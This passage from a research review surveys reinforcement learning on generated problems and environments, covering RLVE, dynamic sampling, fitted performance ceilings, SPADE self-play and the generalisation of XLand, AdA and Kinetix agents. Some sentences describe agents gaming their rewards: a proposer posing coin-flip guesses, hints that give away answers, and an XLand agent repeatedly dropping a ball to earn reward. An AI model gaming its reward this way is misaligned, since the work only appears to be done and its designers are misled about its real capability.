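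Zheng and colleagues reduced the learning rate steadily to zero over each run, which is common practice. Any network would stop improving at the end of such a schedule, so both networks in the test need the same fresh schedule. The optimiser, which carries over information from earlier updates, can also hold a network back. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset it before each new language, so that any decline they measured came from the weights.

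XLand's comparison of its fourth and fifth generations came close to this test, but it could not show a loss of plasticity because too much besides the network differed.

Another approach tests a network's ability to learn without using rewards or exploration. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) takes a network saved during training, gives it newly sampled learning problems, such as predicting arbitrary numbers from the agent's observations, and measures the error that remains after a fixed amount of training on them. The network's plasticity is a baseline error minus this remaining error, averaged over the problems. If the baseline is 1 and the remaining error rises from 0.1 for the initial network to 0.4 for the same network later, plasticity falls from 0.9 to 0.6. This test works even when no suitable task is available, but a network that is slow to fit arbitrary numbers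 might still be able to learn the next useful skill.

Such tests would be useful for long runs like the one in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), which trained an agent for 100 billion steps on Craftax-Classic, a simpler version of Craftax. The agent's gains began to shrink at around 10 billion steps, when it was collecting a diamond in 35% of episodes. At a success rate of p = 0.35, p(1−p) is 0.23, close to its maximum of 0.25, so a lack of mixed outcomes can't explain the slow progress on that achievement. The cause could be the network, the difficulty of working out which of many earlier actions led to the diamond, or worlds in which diamonds are unusually hard to reach. Training a fresh network to match the agent at 10 billion steps, and then continuing its training on the game, would help to distinguish the first cause from the other two.

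## Do language models trained on generated problems saturate?

Language models trained on generated problems saturate when the supply of problems stays fixed. Researchers have got stalled models to improve again by giving them new kinds of problems, or by changing the training method while keeping the old problems. A plateau therefore often doesn't mean the model has reached its limit. No run has lasted long enough to show that the gains would continue.

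### Problems that a program can make and check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can train a language model on any problem whose answer a program can check. For *RLVE*, Zeng and colleagues built 400 environments, each with a text template, a program that generates problems at a chosen difficulty, and a program that scores the answers. The model must solve each problem in text, without running code.

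A checker can sometimes verify an answer without being able to solve the problem. In the integration environment, the generator differentiates a random function and gives the model only the derivative. The model has to find a function with that derivative, and the checker differentiates the model's answer to verify it. For Sudoku, the generator shuffles a completed grid and hides some cells. In both cases checking is much easier than solving, so models can be trained on problems that would be slow to solve even by computer.

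Some environments give partial credit. A model that sorts N numbers and puts x of them in the right place gets a reward of (x/N)¹⁰. In a list of twenty, misplacing two numbers reduces the reward to 0.35, and misplacing ten reduces it to about 0.001.

### Dynamic sampling

*DAPO* (2025) describes dynamic sampling, a way to replace problems that give no gradient. The system discards problems on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and keeps drawing more until the batch is full. Training reached the same performance faster this way.

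Zeng and colleagues used dynamic sampling too. They drew 384 problems at a time, with 16 attempts at each, to fill a batch of 128 useful problems. If 40% of problems are useful, one draw is enough. If only 10% are, the system needs four draws, or 24,576 attempts, to get the 2,048 attempts it trains on. If none are, the batch never fills. A shortage of useful problems therefore slows each training step instead of weakening the updates.

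Discarding problems has drawbacks besides the wasted attempts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that discarding removes the hardest problems along with the easiest, which concentrates training on those of middling difficulty, and proposes making more attempts at hard problems instead. In the experiments in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked at around step 75, and from then on the model did worse with dynamic sampling than without it.

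### Raising the difficulty at 90% accuracy

RLVE also changes which problems the generators produce, whereas dynamic sampling can only pick from those on offer. Each environment starts with its easiest level, 0, and the system draws new problems at random from the levels in use. After every 128 attempts at the highest of these levels (eight problems with 16 attempts each), the system checks the model's accuracy on those attempts. If at least 90% were correct, it adds the next level. An environment uses at most four levels at once, so after the fourth is added, each new level replaces the lowest.

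One environment shows the model a network of points joined by one-way links and asks for a route that visits every point exactly once. Level 0 has three points, and each further level adds one. Suppose the model is practising on levels 0 to 3. The next four checks might go like this:

| Check | Level counted | Correct, out of 128 | Levels in use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (six points) | 109 (85%) | 0 to 3 |
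| 2 | 3 (six points) | 118 (92%) | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | 4 (seven points) | 96 (75%) | 1 to 4 |
| 4 | 4 (seven points) | 117 (91%) | 2 to 5 |

The easier levels in the window remain useful for a while even with a threshold of 90%, well above the 50% at which p(1−p) peaks. With 16 attempts, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time still produces both correct and incorrect answers about four times in five.

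The rule has two weaknesses. It never lowers the difficulty, so it doesn't respond if the model forgets a skill. The difficulty may also lag behind a model that is improving quickly. With 400 environments, a draw of 384 problems gives each environment about one problem, and only a quarter of those come from the highest level. If each training step needs one draw, the rule checks each environment only about every 33 steps.

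### Fixed and rising difficulty compared

To test the rule, Zeng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Base on sorting alone and on multiplication alone. They compared rising difficulty with three fixed ranges of levels: 0 to 1, 0 to 20 and 0 to 100.

With the lowest range, the share of problems that gave a learning signal eventually fell to zero, and the model stopped improving even though the supply of new problems hadn't run out. The sorting generator, for example, could still produce lists the model had never seen, but they were all about three numbers long.

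With the highest range, the share stayed above zero but well below the share with rising difficulty, and the model did worse both on the environment it had practised and on unfamiliar ones. This was partly because many of the problems in that range were impossible. A list's length grows roughly as 3 × 1.1^d, where d is the level, so a list at level 100 would have about 41,000 numbers, but the model's answers were limited to 8,192 tokens.

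The middle range had an unfair advantage, because the test problems for the practised environment came from almost exactly the levels in that range. Rising difficulty still did about as well on those problems or better. A developer could perhaps find a good fixed range for one environment by trial and error, but hardly for hundreds. When Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 256 environments at once, the highest level in use after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12 across environments. They then trained the same models on a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment. The results were consistently worse, even though this range covered every level the models had reached.

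The zeros in that result mean that a model had not passed even the easiest level in some environments after 400 steps. A rule for raising difficulty does not help when the first level is already too hard.

### More kinds of problem

Making sorting problems harder doesn't add new kinds of problems, so Zeng and colleagues also varied the number of environments. They used sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, each containing all the smaller sets. The set of one was multiplication, and the set of four added division, sorting and a number game. They trained the same four models on each set with identical settings and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 environments that were not in any of the sets.

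Every model did better on the unseen environments with each larger set of training environments. The multiplication generator alone could have supplied unlimited problems, so the gain came, as in Procgen, from more variety rather than more problems. However, there was only one set of each size, so a few especially useful environments could account for some of the difference.

One test started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose scores had levelled off after more than 20,000 GPU hours of training on 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, logic and other fields. Training it on all 400 RLVE environments raised its average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 GPU hours, whereas further training on the old problems raised it by 0.49 points in 3,600 hours. None of the environments imitates the benchmarks, which include competition mathematics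 and programming, so some of the skill must have transferred.

The two runs differed in maximum answer length as well as in whether they used new problems. NVIDIA researchers, who had done the continued training for a separate project, allowed answers of up to about 16,000 tokens, while Zeng and colleagues allowed about 24,600. Allowing longer answers can by itself raise a model's eventual score. RLVE's advantage was smaller in a second comparison, which used identical settings and started from a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning for reasoning. There it beat training on DeepMath-103K, a large set of difficult mathematics problems, by about 2 points.

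These experiments used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers built all 400 environments by hand. They tried having leading language models write environments but found it hard to maintain quality without human help. The runs show that RLVE can get past one plateau, but they ended while the difficulty could still rise, so it is unclear whether learning would plateau again.

### Fitted ceilings

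If every training run approaches a limit, a new set of problems might just lead to a higher plateau. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, estimated such limits by fitting a curve to a model's success rate. With R₀ for the rate at the start and R(C) for the rate after an amount of computation C, the curve is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

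A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, B is 2 and C_mid is 2,000 GPU hours. It reaches 40% after 2,000 hours, 52% after 4,000, 57.6% after 8,000 and 59.4% after 16,000. The last doubling uses half of all the computation and adds less than two points.

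Khatri and colleagues trained language models mainly on a set of 53,000 mathematics problems, going through it repeatedly and keeping 1,000 problems for testing. In their longest run, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU hours. A curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half.

The ceiling depended on the training method, even with the same model and problems. The program that generates answers and the program that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same word. Using more precise numbers in the network's final layer reduced this mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches, longer answers and other ways of calculating the updates also raised it. The estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02 across three runs of the final method, so these differences are not just due to chance.

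Model size also mattered. Llama-4 Scout, a much larger model, had a far higher performance ceiling and overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute.

It is less clear how much the choice of problems affects the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues list curricula among the things that mainly affect speed. But in one experiment, permanently dropping any problem that the model had solved at least 90% of the time raised the fitted ceiling. Both can be true if the effect of problem choice on the ceiling depends on the rest of the method. When they removed single parts from their final method, most versions reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in speed.

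They also found that, with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped rising early while the success rate on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems kept rising.

### Is there always a ceiling?

Fitting a curve that has a ceiling will always produce an estimate of one, even if performance would keep rising. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared this curve with one that rises by the same amount with every doubling of computation and never levels off. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters for 200 steps, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on those plus 5,000 coding problems. Both curves fitted the results almost equally well.

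Cheng and colleagues then extended the runs to 350 steps, nearly doubling the computation. The run on mathematics stayed closer to the formula that has no ceiling, while the run with coding problems levelled off. An early fit therefore can't settle whether a ceiling exists, and changing the mix of problems can change the shape of the curve. They note that Meta's April 2026 account of its Muse Spark model also describes training scores that rise steadily each time the number of steps is multiplied by the same factor.

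Khatri and colleagues trained for much longer, about 7,400 steps in their longest run, and levelling off may be easier to miss in a run of 350 steps. Even so, their ceilings are for one model on one fixed set of problems, so they don't show what would happen if a generator kept supplying harder problems or new kinds.

### More attempts at each problem

A saturated model can also start to improve again on its old problems. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) took the saturated model that Zeng and colleagues used and increased the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512.

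The argument concerns correct answers that none of the attempts produce. If most of the reward in a batch is positive, an update makes the sampled correct answers more likely and can take probability from all other answers, including correct ones. On average, an unsampled answer with probability p contributes to this effect in proportion to p²(1−p)^N, where N is the number of attempts. For an answer with a 1% chance, going from 16 attempts to 512 reduces the contribution by a factor of nearly 150. The proof covers only one update to a single-token choice, but in a simulation of many updates, the losses among correct answers also disappeared when N was large.

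These are the results for the real model, with all runs on 64 GPUs:

| Attempts per problem | Extra steps | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 225 | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 535 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 107 | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 191 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

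With 16 attempts, two of the three scores fell between 225 and 535 steps, while with 512 attempts all three kept rising slowly. The training in the last row took about 11,000 GPU hours and added between 1.3 and 2.2 points. On some individual benchmarks, neither method improved consistently.

The extra attempts per problem may not have caused the gain, because the batch was also eight times as large. The runs with 16 attempts per problem used 512 problems per step, or 8,192 attempts in total, while the runs with 512 attempts per problem used 128 problems, or 65,536 attempts. Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches raise the ceiling. When they kept the batch size fixed and varied the attempts per problem from 8 to 32, almost nothing changed. A run with 16 attempts at each of 4,096 problems would separate the two explanations.

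Even with 512 attempts at each old problem, dynamic sampling discarded 38% of the samples. A problem with just a 1% success rate would almost always produce both successes and failures in that many attempts, so more than a third of the samples came from problems that the model solved almost every time or almost never.

### The data, the method or the model?

The method, the model's size and the data can each matter. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling by changing the method and by using a larger model, and Cheng and colleagues got a differently shaped curve from different data.

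The saturated model with 1.5 billion parameters is the most useful case because two teams resumed its training in different ways. BroRL improved the model using familiar kinds of problem, which shows that it had not learned everything it could from them. RLVE's larger gain in far fewer GPU hours suggests that the old problems had limited the model more than the training method had, though the two teams used different benchmarks. Neither result shows how far a model of this size could improve.

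### Hundreds or thousands of environments

By 2026 much of this work had moved from single questions to agents that use software over many steps. An environment for such an agent might be a simulated shop, a code repository or a set of online tools, and it can hold many tasks. Liu and colleagues write in *SPADE* that major laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on environments.

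In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of environments increased from 0 to 1,978. The largest gains came between 10 and 500 environments, and the score was still rising at the end, but more slowly. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, because going from 50 environments to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so one would expect a smaller gain from the second even without diminishing returns.

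He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured separately what it is worth to add environments, tasks or repeated attempts. They used the negative logarithm of the success rate as a loss and fitted curves of the form

L = K·D^(−α) + L∞,

where D is the number of environments, tasks or attempts. A larger α means that adding more helps more. For a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics and coding, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for repeated attempts. Doubling the number of environments therefore removes about 25% of the loss above L∞, compared with 16% for tasks and 7% for attempts. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and subject that they tried.

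With only a few environments, performance plateaued for lack of variety, and adding tasks brought almost no gain. The kind of variety also matters. In a control test, new random content in the same environment had an α of only 0.07, whereas entirely new worlds, such as an unfamiliar repository or app, had 0.44. Even with more variety, L∞ still limits improvement, and the curve can't show whether that limit would move if new environments also became harder.

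Choosing environments to suit the agent can be better than adding more. In *EnvHarness* (2026), agents kept written notes on skills they had learned from software problems. Across four models, agents scored 2.7 to 3.7 points higher with notes from environments aimed at their weaknesses than with notes from the same number of ordinary environments.

Generators can still produce tasks that are hard for recent leading models. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) rebuilt existing environments to make them harder, mainly by making parts of a task depend on one another. Success rates fell in all 18 comparisons, and Claude Opus 5's fell from 87% to 29% on one benchmark. Models trained on successful examples from the rebuilt environments did better than models trained on examples from the originals, so the added difficulty didn't prevent learning. However, this training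 used imitation, not reinforcement learning, so it doesn't test whether the models could have learned from their own attempts.

### Models that write their own problems

A model that writes its own training problems doesn't depend on people to build environments. Two well-known methods from 2025 start from little or no human data. In Absolute Zero, one model proposes problems and solves them. R-Zero trains two copies of the same starting model, one for each role. Both methods reward the proposer for problems that the solver solves only some of the time.

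Liu and colleagues describe two ways self-play can fail. A model with no outside information can't pose problems that go beyond its own knowledge, and it may reinforce its own mistakes. The proposer can also learn to exploit its reward. For example, if it earns the most when the solver succeeds half the time, it can ask the solver to guess coin flips. They cite earlier experiments in which self-play collapsed for reasons like these.

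*SPADE* is designed to avoid both failures. One model writes complete environments as Python programs, then acts in them as the agent. It also writes a hint for each environment, such as a sketch of part of the solution. Its reward as designer is the agent's average return with the hint minus the average return without it. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time with the hint and 30% without, the designer's reward is 0.4. This gap estimates regret, with the hint taking the place of PAIRED's second student.

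The designer's reward has the same weakness as regret, since a hint that gives away a coin flip raises the success rate from 50% to 100%. A hint containing the full answer would earn the designer the most on problems the agent never solves alone. Liu and colleagues describe the environments as fully observed, which would rule out the coin flip, but their sample program is a word-guessing game with a hidden word.

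SPADE gives the designer documents from a large text collection to bring in outside knowledge, along with a memory of earlier environments. It discards programs that don't run. Over one run, the environments changed from simple tasks to longer ones with several stages. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning than it did with the best fixed set of environments. The fixed sets tested included RLVE's problems. SPADE's reward for the designer also worked better than one based on learning progress.

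This is good evidence that a model can write useful environments for itself, at least when it has documents to draw on. The evidence for continued learning is weaker, because the examples of changing environments cover 384 training steps, whereas the saturated model in the BroRL experiment had trained for 3,000. Problems like those that ended earlier self-play runs might appear only later in training.

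He and colleagues roughly estimate when generated data becomes harmful. Performance began to collapse when the ratio of synthetic to real data reached about 1.4 for attempts, 3.4 for tasks and 9.4 for environments. They attribute this order to how closely each kind of data is tied to something outside the model. For example, an environment has to run as a program, while a synthetic attempt may contain steps that could never have happened. If the pattern holds for self-play, generating whole environments should be safer than generating only questions and answers.

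### Learning by taking notes

An agent can also improve without any change to its network. In *AgentGarten* (2026), agents built on a pretrained model play in simulated worlds, where ordinary code tracks objects and rules and a neural network generates the images the agents see. The agents then write down what they learned in a "playbook". The next agents start a fresh conversation with only the instructions and the earlier playbooks.

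In a version of hide-and-seek with one player on each side, played in rounds of five games, hiders were building shelters by the fourth round and seekers were using ramps by the tenth. The original agents from 2019 needed about 25 million games to build shelters and 100 million to use ramps. The paper rightly warns against treating the ratio between these numbers as a difference in efficiency, because the new agents already knew what ramps and walls are for.

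The same procedure ran for four rounds in four other worlds:

| World | Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing with a dog | Engagement score | 13 | 14 | 19 | 19 |
| Two cars on a one-lane bridge | Seconds taken | 71 | 68 | 45 | 41 |
| Herding sheep | Score out of 100 | 60 | 90.1 | 87.6 | 88.3 |
| Moving rocks with a loader | Score out of 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 90.9 |

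Each figure comes from a single attempt, so some of the changes may be due to luck, as the loader's zero in round 2 suggests. The herding score stopped rising once the dogs had penned all four sheep, which left little to improve. *AgentGarten* suggests that new worlds could get harder as the agents improve, but its experiments kept each world fixed.

*EdgeBench* (2026) followed agents for much longer, with at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and about 38,000 hours in total. The five models included some of the strongest of mid-2026. Their combined progress followed an S-shaped curve that levels off, much like the one Khatri and colleagues fitted to training. As with training, a good fit doesn't prove that the ceiling is real, and an agent that has stopped improving on one task may still learn a lot from another.

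## How generally capable are the agents that come out of such training?

An agent can keep learning for a long time and still be good only at the kinds of task it practises. Researchers who call an agent "generally capable" may mean that it does well on new tasks from the generator that made its training tasks, that it can work out unfamiliar rules by trial and error if the generator could have produced them, or that it copes with tasks the generator would never make. The evidence is strong for new tasks from the same generator, good for adaptation to new rules, and patchy for tasks the generator would never make. The best evidence for that last ability comes from agents that got some extra training on the new task.

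Most of the experiments in this section date from 2019 to 2024 and trained networks from scratch in simulated games. They are too old to show what AI agents can do today. They are still useful because the agents trained on no human text or recorded human play, so they learned everything they could do from generated tasks.

### How many tasks does an agent need?

Procgen, from 2019, tests agents only on tasks from the generator they trained on. Cobbe and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of the 16 games and never tested it on the others. Even within a single game, agents in some cases needed 10,000 training tasks before they did as well on new tasks as on familiar ones.

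In many of the games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding tasks also raised the agents' scores on the training tasks themselves. Cobbe and colleagues call this effect peculiar. In supervised learning, a network usually does worse on its training examples when there are more of them, because a large set is harder to fit. They attribute the effect to a curriculum within the large set, where what an agent learns on the easier tasks helps it start earning rewards on the harder ones.

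The choice of network also mattered. Among three sizes of one design, the larger networks learned faster and generalised better. A smaller, simpler design that researchers often used for Atari games almost completely failed to train. Poor generalisation can therefore result from the network rather than the tasks.

### XLand's test set

XLand is a harder test because the goal changes between tasks as well as the scenery. Stooke and colleagues tested the agent on 1,678 pairs of a world and a game, each played with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. The worlds ranged from simple to complicated terrain, and the games covered the full range from cooperative to competitive. The co-players were one that does nothing, one that acts at random, and earlier agents from the project that had trained on simpler versions or smaller parts of XLand.

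None of these worlds or games occurred in training. But the training generator worked in much the same way, so the test measures competence inside XLand. These are the results for the best agent of the fifth and last generation:

| Measure | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 95% | The agent earned some reward on 95% of tasks |
| 10th percentile | 82% | On about nine tenths of goals, it reached at least 82% of the reference score |
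| Median | 112% | On half of the goals, it reached at least 112% of the reference score |

(DeepMind's own summary shows 94% and 110% for participation and the median, a difference too small to matter.)

Participation is a very low bar, since a single rewarded step out of 900 is enough. If the goal is to be near the purple sphere, an agent that runs past it once counts as participating, and so does one that stays beside it for 850 steps.

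The median score of 112% is relative to the best mixture of the test set's own co-players, not to the best possible score, which nobody knows for most XLand tasks. If that mixture can keep a goal satisfied for 400 steps and the new agent manages 448, the agent scores 112%, whether a perfect player could reach 450 or 850. The median shows that the agent usually beat a group of older agents with narrower training.

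The choice of reference also affects where the agent looks best. It scored highest on competitive games, on goals with many conditions and on goals with few options. Stooke and colleagues think this shows that their training helps most in the hardest parts of the space. They may be right, but some of the reference agents had trained only on goals with a single condition, so they set a low standard for goals with several.

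The researchers examined the 5% of tasks on which the agent earned nothing and concluded that even a person could not solve them. All but one required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. In the remaining task, a bug had put the object out of reach. On this basis, their abstract claims that the agent earns reward on every evaluation level that humans can solve. The claim holds for the generated test set but not for the tasks they designed by hand.

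### Tasks the generator would not make

Stooke and colleagues wrote 42 more tasks by hand, including versions of capture the flag and king of the hill. The training generator would produce many of these extremely rarely or never. The final agent's average return across all 42 tasks was 585. No return can exceed 900, so the agent got at least 65% of the best possible average, and probably more, because even a perfect player needs time to reach the objects. This figure is more informative than 112% because it doesn't depend on how good the other agents were.

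The clearest success outside the training range involved a purple pyramid on a high floor with no ramp. The world generator always connected its floors, so the agent had never trained with a place it couldn't walk to. It circled the block under the high floor and then began throwing objects around. A slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor, and the agent froze it in place with its gadget and walked up it to the pyramid. DeepMind notes that behaviours like this often appear accidental but occur consistently.

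In another test, on 500 simple tasks, the researchers changed the agent's goal partway through each attempt, which never happened in training. The agent did almost exactly as well on the new goal as it did when they also cleared its memory at the switch. So it wasn't simply carrying out a plan it had settled on at the start.

The hand-made tasks also show more clearly than the percentiles what improved between generations. In capture the flag, the best fourth-generation agent could reach the opponent's cube but often failed to find its way home with it, while the fifth-generation agent usually got back. In another task, the agent must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of a slope without holding it. The fourth-generation agent kept picking the ball up and dropping it, which earned a reward only while the ball was in the air. The fifth-generation agent threw the ball up the slope and blocked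 it with its body, often pinning it against a wall for the rest of the attempt.

On some hand-made tasks, the agent never earned any reward:

- In the gap tasks, a chasm separates the agent from its target, and the agent has to build a ramp across. It fell in and couldn't get out. Training worlds had no places that trap a player, so it had never needed to avoid one.
- Some tasks require several ramps, one for each of several floors. The agent could sometimes build one ramp but failed here.
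- In another task, the co-player follows the agent, and the agent has to lead it to a certain floor. The agent can't see the co-player's goal, so it would have to experiment to discover that the co-player follows. It never did.

All three failures involve something absent from training, but so does the successful use of a ramp to reach the purple pyramid. It is therefore hard to predict from the generator alone which new tasks an agent will manage.

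### A little more training

An agent that fails a new task at first may still learn it quickly. Stooke and colleagues took the final XLand agent and trained it for 100 million more steps, about half an hour, on each of a selection of the hand-made tasks. They used plain reinforcement learning, with no task filter and no population. For comparison, they trained new agents from scratch for the same time. These are the average returns as a share of 900:

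| Agent | Share of the upper bound |
|---|---|
| From scratch, 100 million steps | 9% |
| XLand agent, no practice on the task | 39% |
| XLand agent, 100 million further steps | 77% |

Because 900 is more than anyone could score, each figure understates how close the agent came to perfect play. Most of the agents trained from scratch scored zero. The agent had completely failed to lead its follower to the right floor before fine-tuning, but with fine-tuning it learned to do so, at least in an easy version of the task.

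Stooke and colleagues also report an average improvement of 340% from fine-tuning, which seems inconsistent with a rise from 39% to 77%. They probably got the larger figure by averaging the percentage gains of the individual tasks. If reward rises from 50 to 450 on one task and from 600 to 750 on another, the gains are 800% and 25%, which average about 412%, but the total reward rises by only 85%.

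The comparison with new agents should account for the 200 billion steps that each agent in XLand's last generation had already trained for. For a single task, training a new agent for longer would take far less compute, provided that it could learn the task at all. General training is worth the extra compute when there are many tasks to learn, or when a new agent never gets its first reward.

### AdA: working out hidden rules

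The 2021 agent mostly had to apply known rules in new places, while AdA, the 2023 agent that *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes, had to discover rules. Its version of XLand adds "production rules". For example, if the yellow sphere comes near the black cube, both might vanish and a purple pyramid might appear. The game can hide the whole rule, or only one of the objects or the relation between them. Many tasks also include dead ends, which are rules that use up something the player needs.

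Each task runs for several *trials* of 10 to 40 seconds so that the agent can experiment. The world resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory. AdA's memory is a transformer that can reach back about 1,800 steps, enough for six of the longest trials, and AdA never got more than six trials on a task in training. It also receives its latest reward as input, which the 2021 agent did not. AdA's weights stayed fixed during testing, so any improvement from one trial to the next had to come from its memory.

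In one hand-made test task, the player has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule turns a particular pair of objects into the cube, and another destroys objects that the player needs. With one or two trials, AdA tried various combinations, sometimes making the cube and sometimes reaching a dead end. With more trials, it used the early ones to find the right pair and the later ones to get the cube by a shorter route. With eight trials, its result in the last one was close to that of a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks.

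The researchers also tested AdA on 1,000 new generated tasks and counted only the reward from the last trial. Extra trials improved the result on over 80% of the tasks, and the largest gain came from having two trials instead of one. With only one trial, AdA did at least as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not weakened its first attempts. A version of AdA trained on a mixture of single-player and cooperative tasks also improved with practice on almost 90% of its test tasks. Two copies of it learned during a task to share the work, for example by passing objects over a wall.

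One limitation is that AdA's first-trial score was the same whether it had one trial or eight, even though it receives the number of trials as an input. A good player with eight trials might use the first purely to explore. The paper suggests that training may have discouraged this, since AdA learned from the rewards in every trial and not just the last.

### The comparison with people

To find out whether AdA adapts as quickly as people do, the researchers recruited 100 players for 30 hand-made single-player tasks. The players first practised on 23 other tasks to learn the controls and how the rules work. Each then attempted every test task once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials. Nobody repeated a task with a different number of trials, because they would have remembered it from the first attempt. This gave about 19 results for each combination of task and number of trials.

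Both AdA and the human players scored higher with more trials. On most of the tasks, AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players' scores, especially over the first few trials. But the players reported lag between their actions and the response on screen, which may have lowered their scores. The researchers therefore also compared the two groups after dividing each group's scores by that group's maximum. This makes it fairer to compare how fast the groups improved, but it removes any information about which group played better.

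"Human timescale" refers to the few minutes AdA spends on a new task. Before that, it had trained for 100 billion steps, more than a century of continuous play. The human players had only 23 practice tasks in XLand, but a lifetime of experience handling real objects.

AdA and the human players also failed on different tasks. In one task, two objects must end up close together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. People worked out that they could push with a third object, but AdA did not. Situations like this are extremely rare in its training tasks. In another task, the player has to combine eight objects on top of a high plateau without knocking any of them off. AdA managed this when it could see the rules, but the human players couldn't, probably because the task demands very precise control.

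A demonstration didn't help AdA with the pushing task. In a small experiment on six tasks, a human expert controlled the agent's body during the first trial while AdA received the images as usual, and then AdA took over. This raised its score almost to the maximum on two short tasks that involved finding an object, apparently by showing it where to go. AdA still failed on the task that needed a tool, and no demonstration in the experiment gave it an ability it had entirely lacked.

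### What AdA's breadth depended on

AdA's developers varied one part of the training at a time. Choosing tasks by difficulty mattered a great deal, as it had in 2021. Level replay and the extended task filter both did much better than uniform sampling, and level replay did the better of the two, particularly when the agent had many trials. They changed the replay rule to score only the last trial of each attempt, because large prediction errors are normal while an agent is exploring, but errors that persist into the last trial suggest that the agent still can't do the task.

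Agents also scored higher on new tasks when they trained on a larger pool of tasks, especially on the tasks they found hardest. The smaller pool had 200 million tasks, made from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, and the larger had 25 billion, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. The bigger of two networks gained more from the larger pool.

Agents could not have run out of tasks in the smaller pool. They trained for 25 billion steps, and each task that passed the filter took up at least 30 trials of 75 steps or more, so they could have trained on at most about 11 million tasks, under 6% of the smaller pool. With only 50,000 games, however, each game would have recurred many times in different worlds. The larger pool's benefit therefore probably came more from its greater variety of worlds and games than from the number of ways to combine them. The language models that Zeng and colleagues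 trained also gained from more kinds of problem.

Simple tasks may also limit how much a larger network can learn. In one experiment, agents trained either in 4,000 varied worlds or in a single empty room with 5,000 arrangements of the objects, and each setting had 50,000 games. In the empty room, results got worse once the transformer had more than 42 million parameters. In the varied worlds, they kept improving up to 75 million, the largest size in this comparison. But the two sets of agents started by imitating different teachers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the teacher from that of the tasks, as the paper acknowledges.

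Large networks also needed a teacher, a trained agent to imitate at the start of training. After 22 billion steps of training from scratch, a transformer with 265 million parameters did much worse than one with 23 million. When both began by imitating a small teacher for 4 billion steps, the larger one was clearly ahead. Imitation helped even when the student was the same size as its teacher and their combined experience was no greater than that of an agent trained without a teacher. The researchers suspect that networks pick up poor internal representations early in training, which a student with a good teacher can avoid. When the student then taught a third generation, the gain was smaller.

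The type of memory affected whether an agent could adapt at all. A plain recurrent network, which has to compress everything it has seen into one fixed-size state, could not adapt to these tasks. Adding attention, which lets a network access particular earlier moments, closed most of the gap with the transformer. An agent trained on up to 24 trials instead of 6, with a correspondingly longer memory, could adapt over more than half an hour of play on one task.

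Each version in these comparisons was a single training run. To justify this, the developers trained five copies of one fairly small version and found that the standard deviation of their median scores was at most 0.04, far less than the differences they report. Other sizes and training methods might vary more. Bigger networks take more computation to run, and when every network got the same amount of computation, the best had 57 million transformer parameters, far fewer than the largest network.

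AdA trained for about five weeks, including a week for its teacher, and had still not converged, according to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. More training would probably have made it somewhat more capable within its version of XLand, though in the experiments on network size, gains had slowed for every model by the end.

### Kinetix

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) studies general competence in a space of two-dimensional physics puzzles. The agent must always make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping it away from anything red, but everything else can change between tasks. A task may contain circles, polygons, joints with motors, and thrusters, and the agent controls all the motors and thrusters. These parts can form a walking robot, a moon lander or a pinball table, so a single agent has to operate bodies of very different shapes.

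Most random Kinetix tasks are trivial or impossible, so Matthews and colleagues used Sampling For Learnability to pick the ones their agent solved some of the time. In preliminary runs, level replay and ACCEL had done no better than uniform sampling. The team trained agents for 5 billion steps on small, medium or large tasks, grouped by number of parts, and tested them on hand-made tasks of the same size, with 74 test tasks across the three sizes.

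The agent solved most of the small hand-made tasks without training on them. It solved a smaller share of the medium ones, and on large ones it improved very slowly and sometimes got worse. Large tasks are harder, and a random large task is also more likely to be impossible, which leaves the agent less to learn from.

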